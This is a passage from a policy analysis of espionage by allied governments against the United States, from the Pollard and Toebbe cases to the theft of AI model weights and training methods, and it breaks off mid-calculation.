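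Barda (2026), in *The espionage affair*, an opinion piece for the Israeli site Ynet, argues that officials leaked the story to defeat Section 224 of the annual defence bill, which would deepen American and Israeli cooperation on military technology, including AI. The timing lends this some support. Barda also objects that the document reportedly contained only "concerns" and no forensic evidence. This objection is weaker, since NBC's source said the assessment identified specific incidents, and the software on the phones would be forensic evidence if investigators preserved it. Barda's weakest claim is that Israel has been careful not to spy on American soil since the Pollard affair, because it assumes the point in dispute.

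In January 1996, a month before the GAO testimony, the press reported that the Defense Investigative Service, a Pentagon security agency, had sent defence contractors a profile warning that Israel was aggressively collecting American military and industrial technology. The profile also treated the ethnic ties to Israel of some Americans with security clearances as part of the problem. The Anti-Defamation League, an American Jewish organisation, protested that this cast suspicion on American Jews in general. The Pentagon disowned the document and said it was wrong to single out ethnicity.

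The profile confused two claims. The first is that foreign services look for recruits among people who share their country's background. The National Counterintelligence Center said this in 1995 about several countries it didn't name, and Pollard's handlers appealed to his attachment to Israel. The second is that people with that background are likely to agree to spy. To establish that, the agencies would need to know how many refused or were never asked. A profile based on the second claim also does harm, because employees who feel under suspicion are less likely to report a recruitment attempt.

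All these objections suggest that officials exaggerate, but the government also has reasons to understate the problem. Diplomats want to protect an alliance, prosecutors want to keep secrets out of court, and an agency that has let a spy in may not want to admit it. Companies hide losses from their shareholders and customers. Discounting the official warnings by a fixed amount therefore won't give a reliable estimate of how much allied spying occurs.

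### From known cases to real ones

Suppose that the public knows of ten cases in which Americans spied for allies. If half of all such cases come to light, there were about 20. If only a fifth do, there were about 50. The calculation divides the known cases by the share that becomes public:

real cases ≈ known cases ÷ share that becomes public

Both versions include the same ten known cases, so studying those cases more closely will not show which version is right. Finding the share requires another method.

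The public learns of a spy only if the United States discovers the spy and then discloses the case. If the FBI caught half of all spies for allies, and the government disclosed 40% of the ones it caught, the public would know of a fifth. Out of 50 spies, the agencies would know of 25 and the public would know of ten. Classified assessments may therefore be better informed than outsiders can tell, but in this example they would still miss half of the spies.

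Historians of Soviet spying in the 1940s can compare the list of people caught with the Soviet cables that American codebreakers later read. Those cables revealed agents who never stood trial, such as Theodore Hall at Los Alamos. No ally has opened comparable files on its spying against the United States.

We also can't assume that allied spies are caught at the same rate as Soviet spies. Defectors, such as the Soviet clerk Igor Gouzenko in Ottawa, exposed some of the Soviet spies. Officers of allied services have much less reason to defect to the United States, so this source of information is largely missing for allied spies. But allied handlers may be easier to catch because they take fewer precautions, as Kim's handler did. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

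The detection rate has probably also changed over time, since the FBI was paying more attention to friendly countries by 1992 than in Pollard's day. A later rise in known cases could mean that allies were spying more, or only that the FBI was catching more of the spying.

### What a clean record proves

Some allies have no public cases. How strongly this suggests that they don't spy on the United States depends on what share of cases become public. The table shows the chance that a country would have no public cases after a given number of real ones, assuming each had the same, independent chance of discovery.

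| Real cases | If half become public | If a fifth become public |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 13% | 51% |
| 5 | 3% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% |

A country that had run ten agents would probably have been found out at least once, even at the lower rate. A clean record is therefore fair evidence against a long campaign of the kind GAO attributed to Country A, but poor evidence against one or two well-placed agents. If a fifth of cases become public, even three cases would all stay hidden about half the time.

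Real cases are not independent, however. One arrest can expose several spies who shared a handler, although Pollard's arrest did not expose Kadish, who had the same handler. If a government kept all of an ally's cases quiet to protect good relations, the public record would show none of them, however many agents it caught. This is most likely with the closest allies, which are also the ones Washington would most want in an AGI project.

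None of the Americans in the table of lesser cases spied for Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. The simplest explanation is that these governments rarely recruit Americans, perhaps because the United States already shares so much with them. But their officers also need agents less. The National Counterintelligence Center warned in 1995 that some allies used their considerable lawful access to collect sensitive information more easily than adversaries could. A liaison officer who reads a file that an American colleague has left open, and reports it home, doesn't have to break in or pay anyone, and would probably never appear in a database of spies.

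The center, which interviewed more than 170 officials at 62 agencies, also found that officials wanted to know whether allies were siphoning off technology from legitimate joint projects but lacked the information to tell. The government had not been collecting this evidence systematically, which is a reason not to infer much from the absence of public cases about allied insiders.

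## Which friendly governments refuse offered secrets, and what being caught costs

Turning down American secrets is better evidence of a government's restraint than having no public spy cases. Two friendly governments appear to have turned them down since 2020, and both seem to have helped the FBI catch the person who made the offer. Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy nuclear engineer, offered submarine secrets to a country the press has identified as Brazil. Nathan Laatsch, who worked in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division, offered secrets in writing to a government reported to be Germany's.

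### Jonathan Toebbe's envelope

On 1 April 2020, a week after the Navy renewed his top secret clearance, Toebbe posted an envelope with a false Pittsburgh return address. It held Navy documents, a memory card with instructions for replying in secret, and a letter that said "This is not a hoax" and asked the reader to forward everything to the country's military intelligence agency. *Criminal Complaint* (Van Tromp, 2021), an FBI agent's sworn account of the case, states that the country received the envelope that month but the FBI's attaché there did not obtain it until 20 December.

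Six days later an FBI agent posing as the country's representative emailed Toebbe, who used the name Alice. Toebbe suspected a trap. He asked for $100,000 in cryptocurrency as proof that the buyer was real, and objected to using a hiding place someone else had picked. He then proposed that the country put a signal on its building in Washington, where he could see it from the street. The FBI arranged one over Memorial Day weekend in 2021, and this persuaded him.

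On 26 June he left a memory card inside half a peanut butter sandwich in West Virginia while his wife Diana, a teacher, appeared to keep watch. The card held design details and performance figures for the reactors of Virginia-class submarines. In a later message he offered the rest of his collection, including operating manuals written for Navy crews, in 51 packages for about $5 million. He had smuggled the papers out a few pages at a time over several years. He also wrote that he had been trained on the warning signs of insider threats and had made sure to show none of them. By the end of August the FBI had paid him $100,000, the sum he had first demanded. It arrested the couple on 9 October.

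Both pleaded guilty in February 2022 to conspiring to communicate restricted nuclear data. The plea bargains called for roughly 12 to 17 years for him, and prosecutors wanted three for her. LAist reported that Judge Gina Groh rejected the bargains that August as "strikingly deficient", although prosecutors said his sentence would be among the heaviest of modern times under the Atomic Energy Act. The couple pleaded guilty again without those limits. On 9 November Groh sentenced him to 19 years and 4 months and her to 21 years and 10 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Nuclear Engineer and his wife sentenced for Espionage-Related Offenses*. An appeals court dismissed Diana Toebbe's challenge in 2023 because she had given up her right to appeal.

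### Nathan Laatsch's email

Laatsch joined the Defense Intelligence Agency as a civilian in 2019, and his division monitored the agency's computers for employees who might be stealing secrets. In March 2025, aged 28, he sent an email with the subject line "Outreach from USA Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) Officer". He wrote that the Trump administration's actions disturbed him and that he would share finished intelligence reports, some raw intelligence and other classified papers. Law&Crime's *Intelligence worker unhappy with Trump admin tried to share classified info* reported that he also mentioned his "intimate knowledge" of how the agency tracked its users.

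To prove who he was, Laatsch attached photographs of two government identity cards with his name and face blacked out. Court records quoted in ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government* show that investigators identified him from details he had left visible on one of the cards. An FBI agent then took over the correspondence.

Laatsch copied reports by hand at his desk, often spending 40 to 60 minutes on each, and carried the notes out in his socks and lunchbox. On 1 May he left a thumb drive with nine typed documents in a park in Arlington, Virginia. A week later he asked for citizenship of the foreign country because he did not expect things in the United States to improve, and said he didn't need money. On 29 May he sent more than 20 further documents from a laptop in another Arlington park, where the FBI arrested him. The FBI controlled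 both deliveries, so no foreign government received the material (Belmore, 2026, *Alexandria man pleads guilty in DIA classified documents case*).

Laatsch first pleaded not guilty, but on 26 August 2026 he pleaded guilty to transmitting national defence information. The maximum penalty is life in prison. Under the plea deal, his lawyers will recommend at least 11 years and prosecutors will recommend no more than 18, according to JNS's *Former US defense intelligence staffer pleads guilty*. The judge will sentence him on 27 January 2027.

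### Who told the FBI?

American officials have not named either country, and the public identifications come from journalists. The evidence that the government informed on the person who offered it secrets is stronger in Toebbe's case.

| | Court documents and official statements | Press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Toebbe's chosen country | "COUNTRY1" | Brazil |
| How the FBI learned of Toebbe | Its attaché in the country obtained the envelope | Brazilian officials handed it over |
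| Laatsch's chosen country | A "friendly foreign government" | Germany |
| How the FBI learned of Laatsch | A "tip" | Germany's BND passed on his email |

A New York Times investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, identified Brazil as the country Toebbe approached, citing a senior Brazilian official and others briefed on the case. The FBI could hardly have put a signal in a foreign government's building without that government's help, so the country did more than forward an envelope. The report says Toebbe's plan backfired almost at once, but the country held the envelope for eight months. The pandemic might explain the delay, or the letter may have sat in the wrong office. Brazilian officials may also have spent some of that time considering the offer.

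The account of Germany's role comes from German media reports that John Schindler, a former NSA analyst, relayed in the Washington Examiner's *Did a DIA spy sell out America because he hates Trump?*. The BND would not comment. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information* mentions only the tip. The most natural reading is that the recipient gave the tip, but another friendly service could have done so, or American agencies could have intercepted the email and preferred not to admit it.

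### Reasons to refuse

A government weighing such an offer has to guess whether the volunteer is genuine and whether the relationship would stay hidden. Call the chance of both *q*. Let *V* be the value of the secrets, *C* the cost of being caught, and *R* the goodwill earned by reporting the offer. A government that cared only about these things would accept if

*qV* − (1 − *q*)*C* > *R*

If *R* is zero and *q* is one half, the secrets must be worth more than the harm the scandal would do. If *q* is nine in ten, they only need to be worth more than a ninth of that harm. Nobody can measure these quantities, but governments can differ on any of them.

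Toebbe and Laatsch both looked like possible traps, because Toebbe wrote anonymously and Laatsch emailed pictures of his badges. Israel and South Korea could be more confident that Pollard and Kim were genuine volunteers. A family friend had introduced Pollard to Colonel Sella, and Captain Baek, the South Korean attaché, had met Kim at an official meeting where Kim translated.

Fear of a trap explains why a government would leave a letter unanswered. It explains less well why a government would give the letter to the FBI, and even less well why it would help deceive the sender. A cautious government might report an offer in case Washington was testing it, but it wouldn't need to help with the deception.

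The alliance is a better explanation. The senior Brazilian official said that Brazil had cooperated because of its partnership with the United States and its intelligence service's friendly relations with the CIA. Presidents Jair Bolsonaro and Donald Trump had also brought the two governments closer than they had been in decades, so Brazil had more to lose than usual. Schindler makes a similar argument about Germany, which relies heavily on American intelligence to stop terrorist attacks. He thinks Germany would never risk losing that intelligence for one disillusioned young man.

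But dependence on Washington didn't stop Israel or South Korea. American troops were helping to defend South Korea when Baek took Kim's documents, and Israel relied on American weapons and aid when it ran Pollard. Dependence also didn't stop the BND from listening to American officials' calls, if the German press reports are right. Interception may have seemed less dangerous to Berlin than running an agent who could confess, and it didn't require giving an American defector a German passport.

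The cases differ more clearly in how much each government needed the material. Germany probably lost little by refusing Laatsch. He chose his documents by guessing what the Germans might want, and Germany already received much American intelligence through official channels. His knowledge of the agency's internal monitoring would have been most useful to a service that had other spies inside the agency.

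Brazil, by contrast, had been working on a nuclear-powered submarine since 1978. It hoped to launch one in 2029 under a $7.2 billion programme, but was struggling with the reactor. Bolsonaro raised the technology on a visit to Moscow in February 2022, and a Russian military official said Brazil had sought a partnership on the reactor's design. ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances, reported that Toebbe's documents were never classified above "confidential", the lowest level. They could still have helped a country trying to build its first naval reactor. Brazil's refusal is the more impressive of the two because it gave up something it wanted.

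Brazil, however, did not face an enemy on its border. Israel expected to fight Arab forces armed with Soviet weapons, and South Korea bordered a hostile North Korea that was trying to build nuclear weapons. Leaders who think their country's survival is at stake may accept a risk to the alliance that Brazil's leaders would not take for a better submarine.

The decision also depends on who receives the offer first. Toebbe asked whoever opened his package to forward it, so someone outside military intelligence probably saw it before the people best able to use it. Pollard's offer went straight to an air force officer and then to LAKAM, and Kim wrote to a naval attaché. Officers who earn praise for obtaining documents have less reason than a foreign ministry to consider the whole alliance.

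We can't tell from two refusals what most friendly governments do with such offers, especially since the public learns about refusals that lead to a sting and an arrest, but not about acceptances that go undetected. Brazil and Germany each turned down one person at one time, and might answer differently if the secrets were more valuable or relations with Washington were worse.

### What the spying governments paid

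Israel apologised in December 1985. Its prime minister, Shimon Peres, said that spying on the United States contradicted Israeli policy, and promised that if the allegations proved true, Israel would dismantle the unit responsible and hold its people to account. Israel disbanded the unit, LAKAM, and returned some of the documents, but its analysts still had what they had learned from them, and Washington could not check whether copies remained. Richelson records that a CIA analyst who reviewed an Israeli book on the case soon asked whether another covert organisation would take LAKAM's place.

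Israel did little to keep its promise of accountability. Rafi Eitan, LAKAM's head, went on to run a state-owned chemical company, and the air force chose Sella to command its base at Tel Nof. The United States protested Sella's promotion, and American prosecutors indicted him in 1987. He soon gave up the command. Losing it was the clearest penalty any Israeli officer suffered, and it resulted from American pressure rather than Israel's promise. President Trump pardoned Sella in January 2021.

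American aid to Israel held at about $3 billion a year for roughly a decade from 1987. That same year, Washington made Israel a "major non-NATO ally", a status that eased military cooperation. American officials may have shared less intelligence for a time, but neither government has published enough to show how much less or for how long.

The longest-lasting consequence for Israel was probably the effort it put into getting Pollard released. For decades Israeli leaders had to use meetings with American presidents to raise a subject that embarrassed both sides. When Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin asked for clemency in 1993, Les Aspin, the defence secretary, objected that the United States had to control which foreign governments received its intelligence. Aspin also cited the damage Pollard had done and claimed that he had put classified information in letters from prison. Benjamin Netanyahu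 asked President Barack Obama for clemency again in January 2011, without success.

South Korea faced milder consequences. It recalled Baek, whose diplomatic status protected him from trial, and is not known to have made any larger concession. American troops stayed in the country, and the two governments kept planning together for a war with the North. Cutting arms sales or intelligence sharing would have weakened an army that Americans expected to fight alongside. The Energy Department's "sensitive" listing came nearly thirty years later and can't be counted as a delayed penalty for the Kim case.

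France suffered more publicity but little measurable harm. The French and American intelligence chiefs reportedly agreed to stop stealing each other's secrets, and a year later their countries' troops fought on the same side in the Gulf War. Hughes Aircraft withdrew from the 1993 Paris Air Show, but no general boycott followed. French companies lost contracts in Brazil and Saudi Arabia after American complaints about bribery, so those losses were not punishment for the spying.

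The French case contributed to the FBI's closer watch on friendly services and to the Economic Espionage Act, which made future spying riskier without ending cooperation with France.

### Do light penalties invite more spying?

Some later events suggest that friendly governments keep spying after they are caught. The alleged French attempt to get information about the V-22 aircraft came three years after the agreement to stop. South Korean intelligence officers were cultivating Sue Mi Terry, a former CIA analyst, long after Kim went to prison. The 2026 assessment that rated the Israeli threat "critical" reportedly described an attempt to plant a listening device in 2025. Officials whose government was caught once and kept its aid, weapons and access can reasonably expect it to keep them if it is caught again.

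France and Israel still had reasons to spy after being caught. France had companies to support, and Israel disagreed with Washington over wars in its region. Their repeated spying therefore doesn't prove that the penalties were too light. The kind of spying may also have changed. No Israeli agent comparable to Pollard is publicly known to have started work inside the US government since 1985. The closest case is the Pentagon analyst Lawrence Franklin, and Israel denies any part in it. Newer allegations mostly concern microphones, phones and interception. Israel may have decided that recruiting Americans was too damaging and moved to methods that are easier to deny, or later agents may remain undiscovered.

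Harsher penalties would have drawbacks for the United States. If Washington punished an ally by sharing less intelligence, the ally would have more reason to spy, since withheld intelligence was one of the grievances behind the Pollard and Kim cases. Pressure on individual officers avoids this problem. Losing his command hurt Sella, an ambitious pilot, without weakening Israel's defenses, and other officers could see what had happened to him.

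People who supply secrets face much heavier punishment than the governments that receive them. Pollard spent 30 years in prison and Kim about seven, while their handlers went home. The Toebbes got longer sentences than Kim, although their secrets never reached a foreign government. But Ben-Ami Kadish served no time for lending documents to Israel.

The threat of long prison sentences did not stop Toebbe or Laatsch. Toebbe told his supposed buyer that he was risking his life. Laatsch knew better than most people how the government looks for spies, which seems to have made him bolder. In a ClearanceJobs commentary, former CIA officer Christopher Burgess quotes him explaining that colleagues would struggle to open a case on him without his noticing. Laatsch also thought he could easily avoid the "stupid mistakes" that had caught others. The threat of life in prison does little to deter someone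 who thinks he has almost no chance of being arrested.

Toebbe later gave a motive that resembled Laatsch's. The Baltimore Banner reported that he told the court he had believed "democracy itself was under collapse" and that his family was in danger. People in that state of mind may not weigh a prison term as calmly as the deterrence argument requires. But Toebbe had good reason to seek sympathy when he gave this explanation, and it is hard to reconcile with his demand for $5 million.

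Despite these failures, the sentences may still deter some people. Court files don't include the employee who thinks about contacting a foreign government, remembers Pollard and deletes the email.

Both men feared exposure and hid their copying from their colleagues, but they trusted a foreign government they knew only from the outside not to expose them. The country's friendliness may have been part of the attraction. In 2019 messages quoted in the NZ Herald report, Toebbe ruled out one plan, apparently a sale to an adversary, as too wrong to consider, and he also had doubts about selling to a friendlier country. His wife replied that she felt "no loyalty to abstractions". But a friendly government has a reason to inform on a volunteer that Russia or China doesn't have.

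Would-be volunteers would be more likely to realise this if governments publicised their refusals. The United States initially wanted to name the country Toebbe had approached, but Brazilian officials insisted on keeping their help secret. Brazil may have wanted to avoid looking subordinate to the United States, or to protect its dealings with Russia. The press eventually reported that Brazil had turned Toebbe in, but Laatsch still wrote his email three years later. Either he had missed the story or he thought Germany would be different.

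## Whether the lessons carry over to AGI secrets

Most of the secrets in the known cases of friendly espionage were on paper. AGI secrets differ in who holds them, how much one person can carry away, how soon they lose value and what a government needs in order to use them. Model weights and algorithmic secrets also differ from each other on most of these points. The entries below on how soon secrets lose value are rough judgments.

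| | Pollard's documents | Wartime atomic know-how | Model weights | Algorithmic secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds them | Government agencies | A government project | A few companies | Researchers at those companies |
| What one person can carry | Suitcases of paper | Methods, from memory or in a notebook | Nothing from memory; terabytes of files by drive or network | The main idea, from memory |
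| How soon they lose value | Days to years | Many years | Months to years, as better models appear | When a rival finds or publishes the same method |
| What the recipient needs | Analysts | Uranium, factories and money | Chips to run the model | Skilled engineers, and chips to train a model |

### Carrying them out

David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research organisation, told the House intelligence committee that AI laboratories hold strategic national assets but operate as open businesses. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, he notes that the laboratories' employees travel, change jobs, publish research and work with outside contractors.

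Weights are easier to guard than paper in one respect, because a computer can limit how fast they leave. Suppose a model's weights are two trillion numbers of one byte each, or two terabytes in all. An insider could send them out over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second in about four and a half hours. If the system let only one gigabyte a day leave the building, the theft would take more than five years.

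But companies have to set and enforce such limits. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about a flaw that he believed would have let any employee copy model weights from the company's servers undetected. He said staff had reported it and managers had left it unfixed for months. This is one anonymous person's account, and he did not know whether anyone had since fixed the flaw.

A government can also learn from a model without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate the answers of a larger one. Just Security reports that three Chinese laboratories used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude. An ally could do the same without an insider. Sella Nevo of RAND told AI Frontiers that nobody yet has a reliable way to put a model online and be sure that users cannot extract sensitive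 information, including the weights.

Stealing an algorithmic secret leaves less evidence than stealing documents. Robert Kim and Nathan Laatsch had to copy documents, but an allied researcher could remember a training method and explain it back in their own country without doing anything a computer could log. Nobody knows what share of document thefts investigators discover, and the share must be lower for remembered methods.

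A researcher can remember the idea behind a method, but building a large AI system also takes code, data and many small engineering decisions, which are harder to remember. Even Jules Guéron, who had spent years on the wartime project, took an exercise book full of notes home to France.

### How long they keep their value

Stolen model weights may stay valuable even though AI companies now replace their leading models several times a year. Harris and Harris argue that a thief still has its own research budget to spend on improving the stolen model, so the victim loses its lead in training the underlying model, and falls behind if the thief also has discoveries of its own. Unlike the intelligence summaries that Pollard delivered, a stolen model that can do AI research could also help build its successor.

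Harris and Harris wrote in April 2025 that the insights researchers were then developing would go into training runs in 2026 and later, so a method stolen early could stay useful for a year or more. But a stolen method can also lose its value without warning if someone else publishes it. The Chinese company DeepSeek published three fairly simple techniques that, according to Harris and Harris, together made training more than ten times as efficient. Anyone who had stolen one of them from an American laboratory would no longer have had a secret after that.

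### What an ally could do with them

Almost any ally could run a stolen model on a small scale. A server with eight of today's advanced AI chips has roughly 1.5 terabytes of fast memory, so two such servers could hold the two-terabyte model described above. An intelligence service could use the model to look for flaws in software or to read through intercepted messages.

Replacing a national workforce of researchers with copies of the model would take large data centres, which few allies have. For this reason, Harris and Harris think the United States could keep an advantage even after a theft if it had far more computing power for running models than the thief. Feith cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei may produce only 1 to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States this year. Most allies make no advanced AI chips and depend on what American companies will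 sell them.

Algorithmic secrets are worth most to a country with a company that already trains large models. France has Mistral, and Britain has many of Google DeepMind's engineers. A better training method would be of little immediate use to a country with neither the engineers nor the chips.

The recipient of stolen weights can use them at once, which makes them more like the rival prices that reportedly helped France sell fighter jets to India than like the IBM plans that went to Bull. Selling access to a stolen model would be risky because rivals could compare its answers with the original's. It would be easier for an ally to keep the model inside its intelligence service.

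### Saudi Arabia's recruits at Twitter

Saudi Arabia's recruitment of Twitter employees is the best-documented case of a friendly government recruiting inside a Silicon Valley company since the French operations. Saudi Arabia, an American partner, wanted to identify people who criticised its royal family on Twitter, now called X. The US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* (2019) alleges that between November 2014 and May 2015, Saudi officials and a go-between persuaded two employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, to look up critics' email addresses, telephone numbers and other private details.

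Abouammo managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa. According to the trial evidence in the US Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison* (2022), a Saudi official met him in London in December 2014 and gave him a luxury watch, which Abouammo later valued at $42,000. The official ran the private office of a member of the royal family who soon became defence minister. The official also sent two payments of $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account in the name of Abouammo's father, and apologised that the second was late.

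A jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022, and he received three and a half years in prison. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee’s Saudi Spying Case* (2025) reported that an appeals court upheld the conviction but told the trial judge to reconsider the sentence. On 11 June 2026, in *Abouammo v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned one count, for obstructing the FBI's investigation with a fake invoice, and returned the case to the appeals court. Abouammo had made the invoice at home in Seattle, so prosecutors should have tried him for it there, not in San Francisco. *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case* (Raymond, 2026) explains that the ruling left in place his convictions for acting as an unregistered foreign agent and for fraud. He had left prison a year before the ruling.

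Alzabarah is more relevant to AGI, because he was a Saudi citizen whom an American company had trusted with access. When Twitter's managers confronted him, prosecutors allege, he asked the go-between and others to help him flee. He left the United States the next day, resigned by email on the way, and soon had a job in Saudi Arabia that let him keep working for the kingdom. He has never stood trial. A researcher from an allied country who came under suspicion could leave just as quickly.

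The two men looked up facts about particular users, which are quite unlike AGI secrets, and nobody has accused them of taking Twitter's technology. Their case is more instructive about money. Abouammo received $242,000 in cash and gifts for information about a few accounts, while Israel first paid Pollard $1,500 a month for access to American intelligence. A rich government could afford to offer far more for a training method worth billions of dollars.

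### Linwei Ding and the limits of the law

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, worked at Google as a software engineer. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026), he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The material described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer. Prosecutors did not list model weights among the stolen secrets.

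While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founded another. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a government-sponsored programme in Shanghai that recruits skilled people to China.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria thought the evidence suggested only an intent "to make money off the Chinese government". Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction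 for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports that he let the trade-secret convictions stand.

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. The fine was $2,500 according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, the State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network, and he is appealing.

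China is not a friendly government, but the ruling also matters for cases involving allies, because the Economic Espionage Act requires the same proof whichever country benefits. An engineer from an allied country who took an American company's methods home and sought a state subsidy for a new company might be in much the same position as Ding. Prosecutors could probably prove theft, but they would struggle to prove that the engineer had meant to help a government.

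Ding's sentence also shows that the law protects a company's secrets much less than the government's. Kim received nine years over seven documents, and Jonathan Toebbe received more than nineteen for submarine papers at the lowest level of classification. Ding took plans for some of the most advanced computers in the world and received less than one year. The offences were different, and Toebbe had tried to sell restricted nuclear data to a foreign state. Still, an insider would face less legal risk stealing from an AI company than from the Navy.

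### Has an ally stolen from an AI company?

No public case has established that an allied or partner government stole secrets from an AI company. The closest case is still unproven. On 13 October 2026, the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced that an OpenAI employee had been charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports the allegation that he hid a recorder in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room to capture confidential talk about the company's AI.

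A court has kept him in custody, though he has not been convicted of anything. Prosecutors argued that he had "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia", according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. He also had a one-way ticket out of the country, according to a court filing reported in Constantin's (2026) *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*. These points are relevant to whether he might flee, but they do not show that he was working for the Saudi government, which prosecutors do not have to prove for this offence. He might have hoped to sell what he recorded, or had some private reason.

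If the allegation is true, the method is worrying because a recorder in that room would have collected secrets from everyone who spoke there, including people whose files the engineer could not open. Harris and Harris recommend moving sensitive research to remote sites because they worry about microphones outside laboratory buildings, but a remote site would not stop an employee from bringing in a recorder.

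The lack of a proven case against an ally is hard to interpret because almost everyone who studies the theft of AI secrets focuses on China. Harris and Harris's study for Gladstone AI centres on China and mentions other powers mostly in passing. It reports claims by laboratory insiders that states were regularly stealing leading model weights, but does not name the states. Feith, whose testimony is also about China, proposes that intelligence agencies identify strategically important companies and ask "how is Beijing trying to acquire or compromise it?" Investigators who ask only that question could easily overlook an ally.

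Some of Feith's recommendations would work against allies anyway. He wants security measures to account for privileged access, conduct, undisclosed affiliations and unusual activity, none of which depends on a person's citizenship. He also warns that an allied company can be exposed to China, and gives the example of Foxconn, a Taiwanese firm that makes AI servers and has long had factories on the mainland. Secrets could leak to China through such a company even if Taiwan's government never spies on anyone.

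Feith calls Ding's case a warning and cites the jury's economic espionage verdict, which no longer stands. The thefts he describes still happened, but without the espionage convictions, the case is weaker evidence that Beijing was behind them.

### A secret that came from an AI

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI revealed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They wrote in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had promptly told the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are not publishing their methods. They also wrote that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

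A discovery of this kind, which a model helped to make, is a different sort of secret from weights or a training method. Because it is mathematics, a specialist could probably memorize the essential part. An ally's cryptographers might also be able to rediscover it using stolen weights. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop such attacks, but someone who has the weights can retrain a model to ignore its safeguards.

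*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. He would not name the algorithms, and he referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. The companies identified themselves two days later. Whitehouse expected the threat to remain "the domain of national security" and out of the reach of criminals.

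It is unclear from Whitehouse's remarks whether the NCSC has the mathematics or only enough information to check that the claim is sound, but either way Britain learned something valuable without having to spy.

Other allies have reasons to want the details. A weakness that lets the NSA read an adversary's messages might let it read an ally's too, and Germany remembers the monitoring of Angela Merkel. An ally might also want to use the weakness against its own enemies. But it does not need the secret to defend itself. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the newer standards do not share the weaknesses, so a government can protect its systems by switching to them. Washington could therefore offer to help allies switch while keeping the method secret, though this would not satisfy an ally that wanted to break codes.

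The secret will lose much of its value as people change their systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027, and the NCSC wants Britain's highest-priority systems moved by the end of 2030. But if the weaknesses let governments decrypt messages, they could still use them on traffic they have already recorded. Rivals may also find the weaknesses independently. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) warned that cryptography is developing more quickly than people are used to.

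### A bigger prize and a bigger loss

AGI would be worth more to a friendly government than anything in the earlier cases. Israel ran Pollard to learn about Syrian drones and Soviet missiles. A government outside an AGI project might believe that its economy, its army and the secrecy of its communications all depended on a machine another country controlled. Brazil's refusal of submarine documents is therefore poor evidence of what it would do if offered AGI.

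This strengthens the case for admitting allies. An ally that Washington shuts out can try to recruit an American, as Israel and South Korea did, so it doesn't need one of its own citizens inside the project. The ally may also think the risk is acceptable, because Washington punished those two governments lightly.

But the same increase in value makes a leak by an admitted ally much worse. Israel could not reproduce the American intelligence system from more than 800 stolen publications, but one stolen set of weights would give an ally a working copy of what the project had built. That copy would be only as safe as the ally's own security, and a spy for China or Russia might reach it more easily there. Admission also doesn't remove the temptation to steal, since Washington could later cut a member off, as it did in June 2026 when it briefly cut every ally off from two Anthropic models.

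Excluding an ally gives it more reason to want the secrets, while admitting it gives its people more access to them. A government can control access more precisely than it can control what another government wants. For weights, this favours limited membership, in which allied officials could use the finished model and share in decisions about it but could not copy it. The ally would then have less reason to steal, and its officials would have little to take.

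The same solution doesn't work for algorithmic secrets, so the argument from harm is strongest for research posts and weakest for seats on an oversight board. Scientists who took their knowledge home would be a problem even if none of them broke a rule, as the British scientists at Los Alamos showed.

### An illustrative calculation

A hypothetical project has 3,000 American staff and could also admit 30 allied insiders. These figures are illustrative. The original Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers, but most of them were not scientists.

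Let *p* be the chance that an American on the project leaks its secrets in a given year if allies are members. If allies are excluded, their governments have more reason to recruit Americans, so the chance rises to *p* + *d*. Let *a* be the yearly chance that an allied insider leaks. The expected number of leaks in a year is then:

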